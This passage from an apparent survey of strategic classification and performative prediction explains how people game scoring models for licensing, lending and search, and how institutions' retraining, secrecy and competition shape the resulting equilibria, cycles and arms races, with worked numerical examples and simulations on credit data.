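To choose 0.7, the body must know how far people can fake and how true scores relate to being qualified, whereas naive retraining requires only the records. In both cases, applicants must know the mark, and the qualified ones must be willing to fake. If qualified applicants refuse, every mark from 0.5 to 0.7 misclassifies 20 per cent of the population, because raising the mark excludes one more qualified person for each unqualified person it keeps out.

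### When faking gets cheaper

If people can fake up to *r* instead of 0.2, naive retraining stops at a threshold of 0.5 + *r*/2 and the anticipating institution sets a threshold of 0.5 + *r*, as long as that is within the scale.

| Reach *r* | Naive mark | Errors | Anticipating mark | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 20% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 1.0 | 0% |
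| 0.6 | 0.8 | 30% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |

When the reach exceeds 0.5, some unqualified people pass even if the cutoff is full marks. The score still carries some information until the reach is 1, when anyone can get full marks.

If faking gets cheaper every round, both kinds of institution keep raising the pass mark, and people's total spending can rise, as it did when the school's books got cheaper. If people's reach is fixed, the mark stops rising after ten retrainings. In this model, the falling cost of faking drives the escalation, and retraining only adjusts the pass mark in response.

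### What accuracy costs qualified people

Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* of a classifier as the average cost to a qualified person of making sure they are accepted. They prove that when an institution improves on the accuracy it would get from the classifier that is best without gaming, it also raises the social burden. The Stackelberg mark gives the institution its highest accuracy and has the highest burden of any mark worth considering. In the licensing example, raising the mark from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the errors, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the rest but adds three times as much faking by qualified people as the first increase did.

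This burden can fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues consider a group whose qualified members tend to have lower scores, and a group whose members find it harder to make the same change in features. In both cases, under mild conditions on how hard features are to change, a stricter cutoff widens the gap between that group's burden and everyone else's.

Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, raising the threshold for a loan increases the extra burden on creditworthy black applicants. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise one and did not observe anyone trying.

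The theory also assumes that people know the classifier and respond perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt that this is true of a newly deployed model, and mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In such cases, they suggest raising the threshold gradually towards the Stackelberg level as people learn. An observer could mistake these planned increases towards a known endpoint for escalation.

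### Committing to use less of the data

Anticipating responses does not always mean being stricter. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies an institution that gives graded scores, such as a search engine ranking websites. Each site has a true relevance *η* and a gaming ability *γ*, which reflects its owner's skill at search optimization or interest in it. If the search engine's score rises by *β* for each unit of the observed data, the site presents *x = η + mβγ*, where *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate, so sites game more when the search engine puts more weight on the data.

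The harm comes from differences in how well sites game the ranking. If every site gamed equally well, the search engine could subtract the same amount from each score and recover true relevance exactly. When abilities differ, it cannot distinguish a relevant site from a well-optimized one.

In their numerical example, *m* is 1, and relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated and equally variable. A naive engine starts with a weight of 1, which was correct when nobody gamed. Each retraining replaces the weight *β* with 1/(1 + *β*²), so the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, settling at the Nash equilibrium of about 0.68. The Stackelberg weight is lower, about 0.59. The average squared error is 0.318 with the Nash weight and 0.289 with the Stackelberg weight, on a scale where a constant score that ignores the data has an error of 1.

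A weight slightly below 0.68 is better. Because 0.68 fits the current data best, lowering it a little barely worsens the fit. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which immediately makes the data more informative.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to because, once the engine deploys it, a regression on the new data gives 0.74, so the data appear to deserve more weight. An engineer who follows the regression will restart the loop, and the weight will return to 0.68. Competition creates the same pressure, since a bank that under-uses credit data will lose out to rivals that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore see the Nash weight as a prediction for competitive markets, and the lower weight as a possible reason for government intervention.

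Commitment can also prevent a cycle. If the data in this example are three times as easy to manipulate, retraining from a weight of 1 produces weights of 0.1, then 0.92, then 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. An institution that commits to the best fixed weight, one third, avoids this cycle.

The case for under-using data depends on what the institution wants to know. An employer may value the ability to prepare for a test as well as the talent the test is meant to measure. In the example with *m* = 1, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the employer cares about, the employer should put more weight on the score than retraining would give it. The theory also assumes that scoring rules are linear, that people know the weight, and that the institution knows how easily they can manipulate the data. A later study in Kenya tested scoring that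 accounts for how hard it is to manipulate the data.

### Learning the response from experience

*Stackelberg regret* is the usual measure of success for an institution that must deploy models to learn how people respond. It is the institution's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had used the best single classifier throughout and people had responded to that classifier. Ordinary regret makes the same comparison but holds people's recorded responses fixed.

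Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) show in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* how badly the two measures can conflict. In their example, the institution has two classifiers, here called A and B.

| People respond to | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 25% |

Suppose an institution is choosing between two models, A and B. Once people respond to the model in use, A makes errors on 20 per cent of them and B on 25 per cent, so A is the better choice. But an analyst who tests both on records collected under A will find that B gets only 5 per cent wrong, and will recommend switching. After the switch, B's error rate rises to 25 per cent, but A looks far worse on the new records, so the institution stays with B.

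In this example, no method can drive both average ordinary regret and average Stackelberg regret to zero. A retraining loop can therefore meet the ordinary-regret standard behind Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures while staying permanently at the worse of two models.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) gives a method that keeps Stackelberg regret low. One person arrives per round, and the institution sees the altered features and the true label, but never the original features or the person's costs. The method makes small random changes to the classifier and uses the resulting losses to estimate which direction of change would reduce errors after people respond. Dong and colleagues assume that only people in the undesirable class, such as spammers, respond strategically, because they thought a classifier's accuracy should not depend on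 honest senders also disguising their emails.

When strategic people are a constant share of arrivals, total regret after *n* rounds grows no faster than about √*d* · *n*^(3/4), where *d* is the number of features. With no strategic people, it grows like √*n*. Leaving constants aside, reducing average regret to 0.1 with 10 features takes a million rounds with strategic people and 100 without them. The institution also changes its classifier after every arrival, which might be feasible for a spam filter but not for an annual admissions process.

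The guarantee of Dong and colleagues applies only when the cost of a change rises more than proportionally with its size and people benefit steadily from a higher score. It therefore does not cover the licensing test, where a person gains nothing from a near miss. Chen and colleagues handle such all-or-nothing decisions by assuming that the institution knows the maximum distance *δ* people can move their features.

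Their method, Grinder, uses the fact that a person's true features lie within *δ* of the features they present, so anything they might have presented to another classifier lies within 2*δ* of those presented features. Any classifier whose boundary is further away than 2*δ* would have given this person the same verdict whatever they did. The institution can therefore work out, without deploying them, how many such classifiers would have erred. Over *T* rounds, Grinder's regret grows roughly like √*T*, with extra factors that depend on how finely people's responses divide up the possible classifiers. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. However, Grinder requires a great deal of computation, and they present it mainly as proof of what an institution could learn in principle.

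Both guarantees assume that people see the current classifier and care only about the current round. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the institution choose its classifier at random, but people still see the chosen classifier before they respond. A firm that deals with the same bank for years might accept a worse result today to mislead the bank about how the firm will behave later. A well-known result on pricing suggests that a leader cannot learn effectively from such a follower. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that learning can improve the leader's results on average, even when the follower is fully strategic. That makes the assumption that followers are short-sighted less worrying, but it does not extend the regret guarantees to followers who plan ahead.

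### How the slower side comes to lead

In the standard account, the institution leads because it publishes a model and people then respond to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that which side leads depends on how often each side updates.

Suppose spammers redesign their emails once a week and the filter retrains every few hours. The filter adapts within hours of each redesign, so a spammer's results for the week depend mostly on the filter's response. A sensible spammer therefore designs emails to provoke the most favourable response, as a Stackelberg leader would. If the filter instead stays the same for months, spammers can adapt fully to it, and the filter's operator leads. As an example of users leading, Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to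 the apparent shortage, and returned when fares had risen.

They prove that when one side updates much faster than the other, play approaches the Stackelberg outcome with the *slower* side as leader. A fast institution only needs to keep retraining. A slow institution must also experiment with its model to learn how people respond, because simply retraining at long intervals would lead to a Nash equilibrium instead.

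An institution may do better by moving second. In one of their examples, a regression predicts an outcome from a feature that people can raise by up to *B*. If everyone raises it by *μ*, the best-fitting weight falls from 1 to 1/(1 + *μ*²), and each person's prediction rises by *μ*/(1 + *μ*²). The results for *B* = 2 are as follows.

| Who leads | Amount people fake | Weight on the feature | Gain in prediction | Institution's avoidable loss |
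|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people move first, they fake half as much, because they know that more faking would make the institution discount the feature further. Both sides end up better off. When *B* is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

This regression has no constant term. If it had one, the institution could subtract a shift that everyone makes equally, and the loss would disappear whoever moved first. Zrnic and colleagues also study a logistic regression in which only unqualified people fake their features, and prove that both sides do at least as well when people move first as when the institution does. Subtracting a constant is not enough to remove the effect of faking in that case.

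A more serious limitation is that these results treat "people" as a single player. One spammer among thousands barely affects the next filter, so each has reason to fake as much as possible and leave the restraint to others. Drivers who coordinate by group chat might be able to act together and lead, but unconnected loan applicants probably could not. The theory also assumes that people learn, over many rounds, how the institution reacts to them. In some evolutionary models, faster retraining makes matters worse.

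### Keeping people in the dark

People can still guess at a hidden model from earlier decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the *price of opacity* as the institution's error when people must estimate the classifier, minus its error when they know it.

In the licensing test, this price can be positive or negative. Suppose the licensing body hides its pass mark and everyone has the same slightly wrong belief about it.

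| True mark | What people believe | Errors if hidden | Errors if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 15% | 20% |

In the first row, qualified people with true scores below 0.65 fake up to 0.65 and fail, while those between 0.65 and 0.7 think they are safe and fail too. Even the smallest underestimate would have the same effect. The mark of 0.7 works only if qualified people know exactly how much to fake, so it fails if kept secret. The mark of 0.5 makes no allowance for faking, and keeping it secret helps because fakers miss it. Once people work out the mark, the error returns to 20 per cent.

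Ghalme and colleagues mainly study the first kind of institution, which adopts a classifier designed to withstand gaming and then hides it. They prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the number of people whose outcomes change because they don't know the classifier is more than twice the number of errors it would make if it were public. All of these people would have been accepted under the public classifier but are refused when it is hidden.

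They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using the site's own risk ratings as the correct answers. Simulated applicants estimated the classifier from a sample of other people's results and changed features such as their available credit. Hiding the classifier added about 9 percentage points to the error when samples were small, and still added about 4 with samples of 4,096. With small samples, about half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under the public classifier were refused.

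Applicants with few contacts did worst. Ghalme and colleagues describe one user on the site's social network who would have been approved without changing anything. Nearly all of this user's contacts had been turned down, so the user changed features in the wrong direction and lost the loan. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, in which groups that learn from different samples of past decisions get unfairly different results.

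These applicants' behaviour was simulated, and real borrowers may guess better or worse. Either way, an institution that hides its classifier loses the ability to predict how people will respond. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the institution somehow knew how people form their estimates, it could design a classifier that accounts for them.

Ghalme and colleagues consider a single deployment. Shao, Xie and Yang consider repeated updates in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025). In their model, an institution keeps updating its classifier while people see only earlier versions, as when universities publish last year's cut-offs. People respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, in which each classifier counts *γ* times as much as the one after it. When *γ* is near 0, they respond almost entirely to the latest of these classifiers,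 and when it is near 1, they weigh them all about equally.

In the worst case, hiding the current classifier multiplies the institution's mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* = 0.9, or by the number of different original profiles that people could alter to look the same. Long memories add mistakes because people keep responding to classifiers the institution has already abandoned, so their altered features reveal less about their original profiles.

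Shao and colleagues assume that some classifier in the available set would make no mistakes once people responded to it. If the set is also simple enough to learn, the total number of mistakes has a limit even when the classifier is hidden. Secrecy then makes the error rate take longer to settle, but it still settles. Their result covers institutions that don't randomize and face a worst-case sequence of people, so it does not show that hiding a classifier usually causes this much delay.

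An institution can also disclose part of its model. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a case where regulation requires some disclosure but not all of it. The institution chooses its classifier and a set of possible classifiers to publish, and people respond to the set. They agree that openness can help the institution, but point out that full disclosure may not be the best policy. The institution is still trying to move first, and to choose the set well it needs to know how people act when they are unsure which classifier they face.

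## Theory: populations that cycle instead of settling

Loan applicants tend to copy what worked for someone they know and rarely calculate a best response to a lender's model. Lenders watch their competitors in a similar way. *Evolutionary game theory*, which biologists developed in the 1970s to explain conflicts between animals, studies populations that learn like this. Its standard rule is the *replicator dynamic*, under which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and declines if it earns less, with faster change when the gap is larger. Such a population can settle, but it can also cycle, because the best strategy depends on what everyone else is doing.

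### Lenders and applicants who copy success

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) applies this rule to lending. Good users would repay a loan and bad users would default. A good user can apply as they are or *adapt*, which means spending resources to improve an application that was already good enough. A bad user can spend a little to fake a better application, or spend more to improve and become able to repay.

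Lenders can be lenient, moderate or strict. Lenient lenders accept everyone and never earn more than moderate ones, so Couto and colleagues leave them out of the main analysis. A repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 50. A loan is worth 50 to a user, adapting or improving costs 5, and faking costs 1. Each cell lists the lender's payoff, then the user's.

| | Good user applies as is | Good user adapts | Bad user fakes | Bad user improves |
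|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | 10, 50 | 10, 45 | −50, 49 | 10, 45 |
| Strict lender | 0, 0 | 10, 45 | 0, −1 | 0, −5 |

Strict lenders catch fakers, but they also turn away good users who have not adapted and bad users who have genuinely improved.

Bad users gain 4 more by faking than by improving, whichever lender they meet, so faking takes over among them. If half the users are good, a moderate lender then gains 5 per applicant from good users and loses 25 to fakers. Strict lenders avoid those losses, so they spread. Once more than a tenth of lenders are strict, good users do better by adapting, because the risk of losing a loan worth 50 outweighs the cost of adapting, which is 5. Every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried led to the same state, in which all lenders are strict, all good users adapt and all bad users fake.

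The lenders make no mistakes in this state, but every good user pays 5 to prove they are already good, and every bad user pays 1 for faking that doesn't work. If bad users could also choose to do nothing, they would stop faking, but good users would still have to pay.

If more than five-sixths of users are good, the population can also settle into a state with moderate lenders, good users who apply without adapting, and bad users who all fake. Profits on the good loans then cover the defaults. A lender that became strict would lose its good customers, because none of them have adapted.

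### Better detection, and a cycle

The outcome changes if moderate lenders can detect fakers perfectly. They then never earn less than strict lenders, and once they make up more than 8 per cent of the market, bad users do better by improving than by faking. From 96 per cent of starting points, all lenders end up moderate, good users spend nothing and bad users improve. Couto and colleagues concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption.

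They therefore also consider *recourse*, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. Strict lenders now accept bad users who improve, while moderate lenders still cannot spot fakers. This can produce a cycle. Suppose again that half the users are good, and that all the good users apply without changing anything. When fewer than 8 per cent of lenders are strict, bad users do better by faking than by improving, so faking spreads. When more than 20 per cent of bad users fake, strict lenders earn more than moderate ones, so more lenders become strict. Improving then becomes the better choice, and faking declines. Strict lenders then mostly turn away good customers, so lenders switch back to being moderate and faking returns.

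Populations with other starting points settle. If every strategy is equally common at first, about 65 per cent of lenders end up strict, all good users adapt and all bad users improve. Every applicant can then repay and every lender accepts them, so both types of lender earn the same.

The resting state is not clearly better than the cycle. Lenders make no errors at the resting state, but every user spends 5. At the centre of the cycle, where 8 per cent of lenders are strict and 20 per cent of bad users fake, lenders get about 13 per cent of decisions wrong, but users spend only 2.1 on average.

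In these equations the cycle keeps a constant size, which depends on where the population started. But small changes to a model of this kind, such as letting everyone update once a month instead of continuously, can turn closed loops into spirals. The order of events (lenders ease, faking spreads, lenders tighten, users improve) is therefore probably a more reliable prediction than a cycle that repeats for ever.

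### Why faster lenders can end up worse off

Couto and colleagues also vary how quickly lenders adapt relative to users, to represent the speed of retraining. In one set of runs, 85 per cent of users are good, a repaid loan earns 20, and strict lenders do not offer recourse. The population can then settle with either strict or moderate lenders. When both sides adapt at the same speed, 30 per cent of starting points lead to the moderate state, in which bad users fake and get loans. When lenders adapt five times as fast as users, 52 per cent do, even though lenders earn 9.5 per applicant in the moderate state and 17 in the strict one.

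To see why, suppose that half the lenders are strict, 80 per cent of good users have not adapted, and all bad users fake. Good users would gain an average of 20 by adapting, and moderate lenders earn 6.1 more per applicant than strict ones. Good users therefore start to adapt, which would eventually make strict lending more profitable than moderate lending. But lenders also start to turn moderate, which would make adapting pointless. If both sides move at the same speed, enough users adapt in time and the lenders end up strict. If lenders move five times as fast, nearly all of them turn moderate before enough users have adapted, and good users stop adapting.

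How fast lenders adapt matters here only because the system can settle in two different states. In the first example, where half the users were good, lenders end up strict however fast they adapt.

Zrnic and colleagues found that a much faster institution lets users lead and that both sides can gain from it. The users' preferred outcome also becomes more likely in the lending game. If users led there, they would choose the moderate state, where every one of them gets a loan at the lowest possible cost. The effect on the institution differs between the two models because its possible responses to faking differ. In Zrnic and colleagues' regression, users who lead fake less so that the institution will not discount the feature they fake. The lenders have only two thresholds to choose from and stay moderate even when every bad user fakes, so users would gain nothing from faking less.

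Couto and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they model many lenders instead of one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same equations would describe a single lender that kept moving its branches towards whichever threshold had recently earned more. Users' foresight also matters. In Zrnic and colleagues' model, users act together and learn how the institution will react. In the simulations, the faster side updates 100 or 200 times for each move by the slower one. Users in the lending model only copy strategies that currently have higher payoffs, so even fast lenders end up strict from nearly half of the starting points.

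### Several learners and chaos

Institutions also change each other's data. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that tightens its approval threshold and so sends more applicants to its rivals.

Repeated retraining can still settle in such a market, but the condition is harder to meet. Farina and Perdomo cite a result by Narang and colleagues that guarantees convergence if the squares of all the learners' contraction factors add up to less than 1. If each learner has a factor of 0.3, at most eleven learners can meet this condition. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every learner uses a no-regret method, their joint history of models forms a stable mixture however many learners there are, although the individual models may never stop changing.

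Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study how those individual models change from round to round. Their motivating example is hedge funds that predict a price and shift it by trading on their predictions. In their model, higher predictions push the outcome down. Each learner divides a fixed total weight among the features. In every round it moves weight towards the features that would have reduced its error, much as the replicator dynamic moves a population towards strategies that do better than average. The *learning rate* sets the size of these moves.

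If the learning rates are small enough, the learners converge to the performatively stable point, which in this model is also optimal. The theorem requires some technical conditions, including that no learner's rate is too many times larger than another's. But if the rate is fixed and the learners' combined influence on the outcome is large enough, the models can become *chaotic*. Piliouras and Yu use this term to mean that there are infinitely many starting points for which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. A tiny error in measuring the current model can therefore ruin a forecast of the model some rounds later, even though the rule involves no randomness.

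Piliouras and Yu's simplest example has two independent features with variances of 3 and 7. All learners start with a weight of 0.2 on the first feature, for which the stable weight is 0.7. The learners' combined influence is 14, so if they all raise a prediction by 1, the outcome falls by 14. Piliouras and Yu report chaos at a learning rate of 0.05, but the same formula gives very different behaviour at lower rates.

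| Learning rate | Weight on the first feature, by round | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2, 0.528, 0.652, 0.684, 0.694 | Rests at 0.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.2, 0.990, 0.756, 0.613, 0.819 | Alternates between about 0.46 and 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.2, 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 | Chaotic |

With large steps, the learners overshoot the stable point and overcorrect. At a rate of 0.05, paths that start at 0.2 and 0.21 are only 0.0002 apart after one round, but after nine rounds one is at 0.45 and the other at 0.59. The prediction error is also chaotic.

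Adding learners has the same effect as taking larger steps. At a rate of 0.05, eight learners with an influence of 1 each would settle at 0.7, but nine would not. Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed rate, chaos occurs once the learners' combined influence is large enough, so a low rate does not prevent chaos if more learners keep arriving.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the model. An outcome that falls by 14 when predictions rise by 1 is an extreme response, and the proof of chaos assumes that all learners start from the same model and use the same rate. Piliouras and Yu also point out that the features do not respond to the models, whereas in strategic classification they would. This makes their result better evidence about competing forecasters than about people gaming a filter.

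### When users want the model to be right

Bad users in the lending model profit from the lender's mistakes. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which everyone wants accurate predictions. The population consists of groups, such as speakers of different dialects who use the same voice assistant. Groups that get more accurate predictions grow as satisfied users invite friends, and the others shrink. The institution retrains its model on the changing mix of groups.

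Suppose one model is right for 90 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, and the reverse is true of another model. If group A makes up 60 per cent of users, the first model is the better choice overall. Group A then gets better predictions and grows, which makes the first model an even better choice, until only group A is left and accuracy has risen from 82 to 90 per cent.

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the loop generally settles when the institution always deploys the most accurate model available. Retraining and changes in the mix of users both raise overall accuracy, so the loop cannot return to an earlier, less accurate state, and a cycle like the lenders' is impossible. Several groups can coexist at an equilibrium, but any small change in the mix pushes the population away from it. The error rate ends no higher than it started, partly because the users the model served badly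 have left.

Real training methods do not maximize accuracy exactly, and this can let groups coexist. Saig and Rosenfeld trained a neural network on handwritten digits from two groups, one with mostly even digits and the other mostly odd. They deliberately mislabelled a fifth of each group's more common digits. The network memorized many of the wrong labels, which did the most harm to the group that supplied them. Each group therefore did better when the other was well represented, and the simulated population settled on a mix of the two, at which accuracy was 80.4 per cent.

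In another test, one group had ordinary photographs and the other had their mirror images. A network trained on an even mix was right 93.5 per cent of the time, against 92.6 per cent when only one group remained. The even mix was better for everyone, but it was unstable. The institution could stabilize it by giving extra weight to whichever group was shrinking, but it had to plan for the population's response instead of just fitting the latest data.

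### What unlimited escalation requires

Cycles and chaos are different from escalation. The learners' weights stay between 0 and 1 however much they fluctuate, and no user in the lending model ever spends more than 5. These models could not produce unlimited growth even if it were common in practice, so their cycles are not evidence against it. The replicator dynamic also cannot introduce a new trick, because a strategy spreads only when people copy it from someone who already uses it.

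An arms race can continue indefinitely only if something outside the basic game keeps changing. Gaming might keep getting cheaper, for example. In the school example, the cut-off rises without limit if the price of books keeps halving, but total spending levels off just below $40,000, because no family will pay more than the $200 a place is worth to it and only 200 families have from 101 to 300 books. As long as people don't pay more than they stand to win, total spending can grow without limit only if the prize or the number of people competing for it does.

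A steady supply of new tactics could also keep the race going. If each new tactic evades the existing defences, the institution's model has to become more elaborate, even if neither side increases its yearly spending. A theory of this process needs an open-ended list of tactics, but most of the existing theory assumes a fixed list.

The best-known equations for arms races between countries leave out the prize and produce runaway spending more simply. Lewis Richardson devised them after studying the causes of the two world wars, and *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) extends them. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of armament, *x* changes at the rate *ky − ax + g* and *y* at the rate *lx − by + h*. Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, *a* and *b* measure how strongly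 the cost of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* measure its hostility. Armament settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*. With *a* and *b* at 1, *k* and *l* at 0.5, and *g* and *h* at 1, both sides settle at 2. If *k* and *l* are 1.2 instead, both sides' armaments grow exponentially.

Delay can destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. In Faria and Martynyuk's version, each side responds to past armament levels, and the first of these examples settles only if the delay is below about 1.05 time units. With a longer delay, the two sides overshoot and oscillate. A lender that waits a year to learn who defaulted has a similar problem, although nobody has fitted Richardson's equations to lending. The equations also ignore budgets, so the exponential growth they predict cannot last in any real contest.

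Some recent models include changing costs or growing capabilities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) lets the cost of gaming depend on the classifier. It also describes related work by Sommer and colleagues, who model a market for services that alter people's features. The classifier affects demand for these services, and therefore the price of gaming. But the institution anticipates the current equilibrium price, so the model covers one adjustment, not costs that fall year after year.

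*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) analyses spending on AI by cyber attackers and defenders. Its arms race ratio divides the harm from an extra unit of attacking AI by the protection from an extra unit of defensive AI. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. Attacking AI also makes existing defensive AI less effective, which raises the ratio more when the defender has invested more. A ratio above 1 does not necessarily lead to runaway spending, which also depends on what each side pays and how it responds.

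*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) comes closest to a model of open-ended escalation. Nagaraj and Lee study attacks on financial firms that use AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as make predictions. If many firms build their agents on the same underlying model, one attack may work against all of them, so the attacker's potential gain can grow with the number of firms while the cost of the attack does not. Attackers and defenders also develop their capabilities in response to each other. Detection loses its value as attackers improve, so the defender has to keep rebuilding it. Removing a dangerous function from the agents protects against attackers of any ability. Retraining a fraud filter is closer to detection. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and leave fitting the model to real data for later work.

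## Simulations and tests on recorded data

Researchers can make a simulated population more realistic by starting from the records of real people. A typical study uses records of past borrowers and adds a rule for how each borrower would change their features in response to a model. A program trains a model on the records, then applies the rule to everyone and retrains on the altered records, many times over. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such data *semi-synthetic* because it combines real people's records with simulated responses.

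The alternative would be to deploy many different models and record how real people respond to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has done this. The record would cover only the models deployed, and using bad lending models on real applicants could be expensive or unethical. This approach would also be slow. In one credit-scoring simulation, Lee and Zrnic ran some of their retraining methods for 2,000 rounds, and a bank that retrains monthly would need about 167 years to do the same.

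As in any simulation, the researcher chooses the response rule. If the rule makes people shift their features smoothly and only slightly, the contraction theorem already guarantees that the loop will settle. Researchers can then use real records to measure how quickly it settles and how many mistakes the model makes, but not to find out whether borrowers would follow the rule.

### A simulated lender

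Most later work builds on the simulation in Perdomo and colleagues' original paper. They used *Give Me Some Credit*, a data set from a 2011 Kaggle competition, and kept 18,357 borrowers, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of their ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Their labels, which recorded whether they had defaulted, never changed, so every response was gaming.

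The bank predicted default with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Applicants followed the rule described earlier, shifting each changeable feature by *ε* times its weight to lower their predicted risk. The features are measured in standard deviations, so if a feature has a weight of 0.1, every applicant shifts it by 0.1 standard deviations when *ε* is 1 and by 10 when *ε* is 100.

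Perdomo and colleagues tried *ε* values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when *ε* was small and failed when it was too large. Of these values, the theorem guarantees convergence only for 0.01, because its limit for this loop is below 0.03, but retraining also converged with far more gaming than that. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimal model at *ε* = 25 and oscillated at *ε* = 100.

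At *ε* = 80, they also tracked the full model's accuracy over about 30 rounds, and it stayed near 70 per cent. Always predicting no default would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Even heavy gaming reduced accuracy only a little here, partly because applicants couldn't change the other seven features.

This rule also moves every applicant by the same amount, so a bank whose model has a freely adjustable constant term could use it to cancel the shift. The other weights would then never change, whatever the value of *ε*. The paper's training objective penalizes large parameters, including the constant, so cancelling a big shift incurs a larger penalty. Whether the loop settles under heavy gaming thus depends on whether the bank's training objective penalizes the constant, as well as on the applicants.

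The software package WhyNot includes this simulator, which has made it easy to reuse. By default, applicants return to their original features before each round and then respond to the new model. In a code comment, a programmer calls for more varied response rules, including some in which people do not make a best response. Several later studies use the same data set, and some adapt the same code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent studies would be.

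### Changing how applicants respond

Brown and colleagues used the same credit data but added memory, so that each round's data also depended on earlier rounds. In one version, 70 per cent of each round's data came from people responding to the current model, and the rest carried over from the round before. In another, three groups learned about new models at different speeds. Both versions settled much faster when *ε* was low. When *ε* was high, the models began to repeat in a regular cycle, which they note did not happen in the full simulation without memory.

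One likely reason is that people who respond to different models shift by different amounts, so the bank can no longer cancel their responses with a constant. Both simulations used the same borrowers' records, so changing the assumed response was enough to produce a cycle.

Both simulations let applicants react to the exact weights in the bank's model. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote Izzo and colleagues, who doubt that people would do this unless most of them were data scientists. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses a rule that doesn't require applicants to know the weights. A rejected applicant replaces their changeable features with those of another person picked at random. Each new value therefore comes from a real borrower, whereas a calculated shift can produce an applicant with an impossible number of loans.

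The bank in Mofakhami and colleagues' simulation used a small neural network. The original theorem doesn't cover this case because the network's loss is not convex in its parameters. They proved a different theorem, which tracks the network's predictions rather than its parameters. Under this theorem, the predictions change in each retraining by at most a multiple of their previous change, plus a small allowance for what the network cannot fit. If the multiple is below 1, the predictions settle to within a small range.

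The multiple depends on *δ*, the lowest chance of rejection any applicant faces. Each person's actual chance of rejection is *δ* plus the bank's prediction.

| *δ* | Chance of rejection | Multiple in the theorem | Does the theorem guarantee settling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90–100% | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 70–100% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 40–100% | 3 | No |
| 0.1 | 10–100% | 18 | No |

The simulations agreed with the theorem. Retraining converged at *δ* = 0.7 and 0.9, including for networks with larger hidden layers. But a bank with either value would be unusual. At *δ* = 0.9, it rejects even the best applicant nine times out of ten, so nearly everyone swaps features whatever the model predicts. Retraining converges because the model has very little influence on who responds. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for a bank that accepts most good applicants.

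Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that the settled network relies less on the features people can change. In the retraining data, those features have become partly random while the labels have stayed the same, so the features predict default less well. Retraining made the same correction in the earlier example of padded bank balances.

The bank can also change how it retrains. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) tested retraining with data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, again using the Kaggle credit data. Including the older data helped retraining reach a stable point more effectively. This fits Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for institutions that keep all their data.

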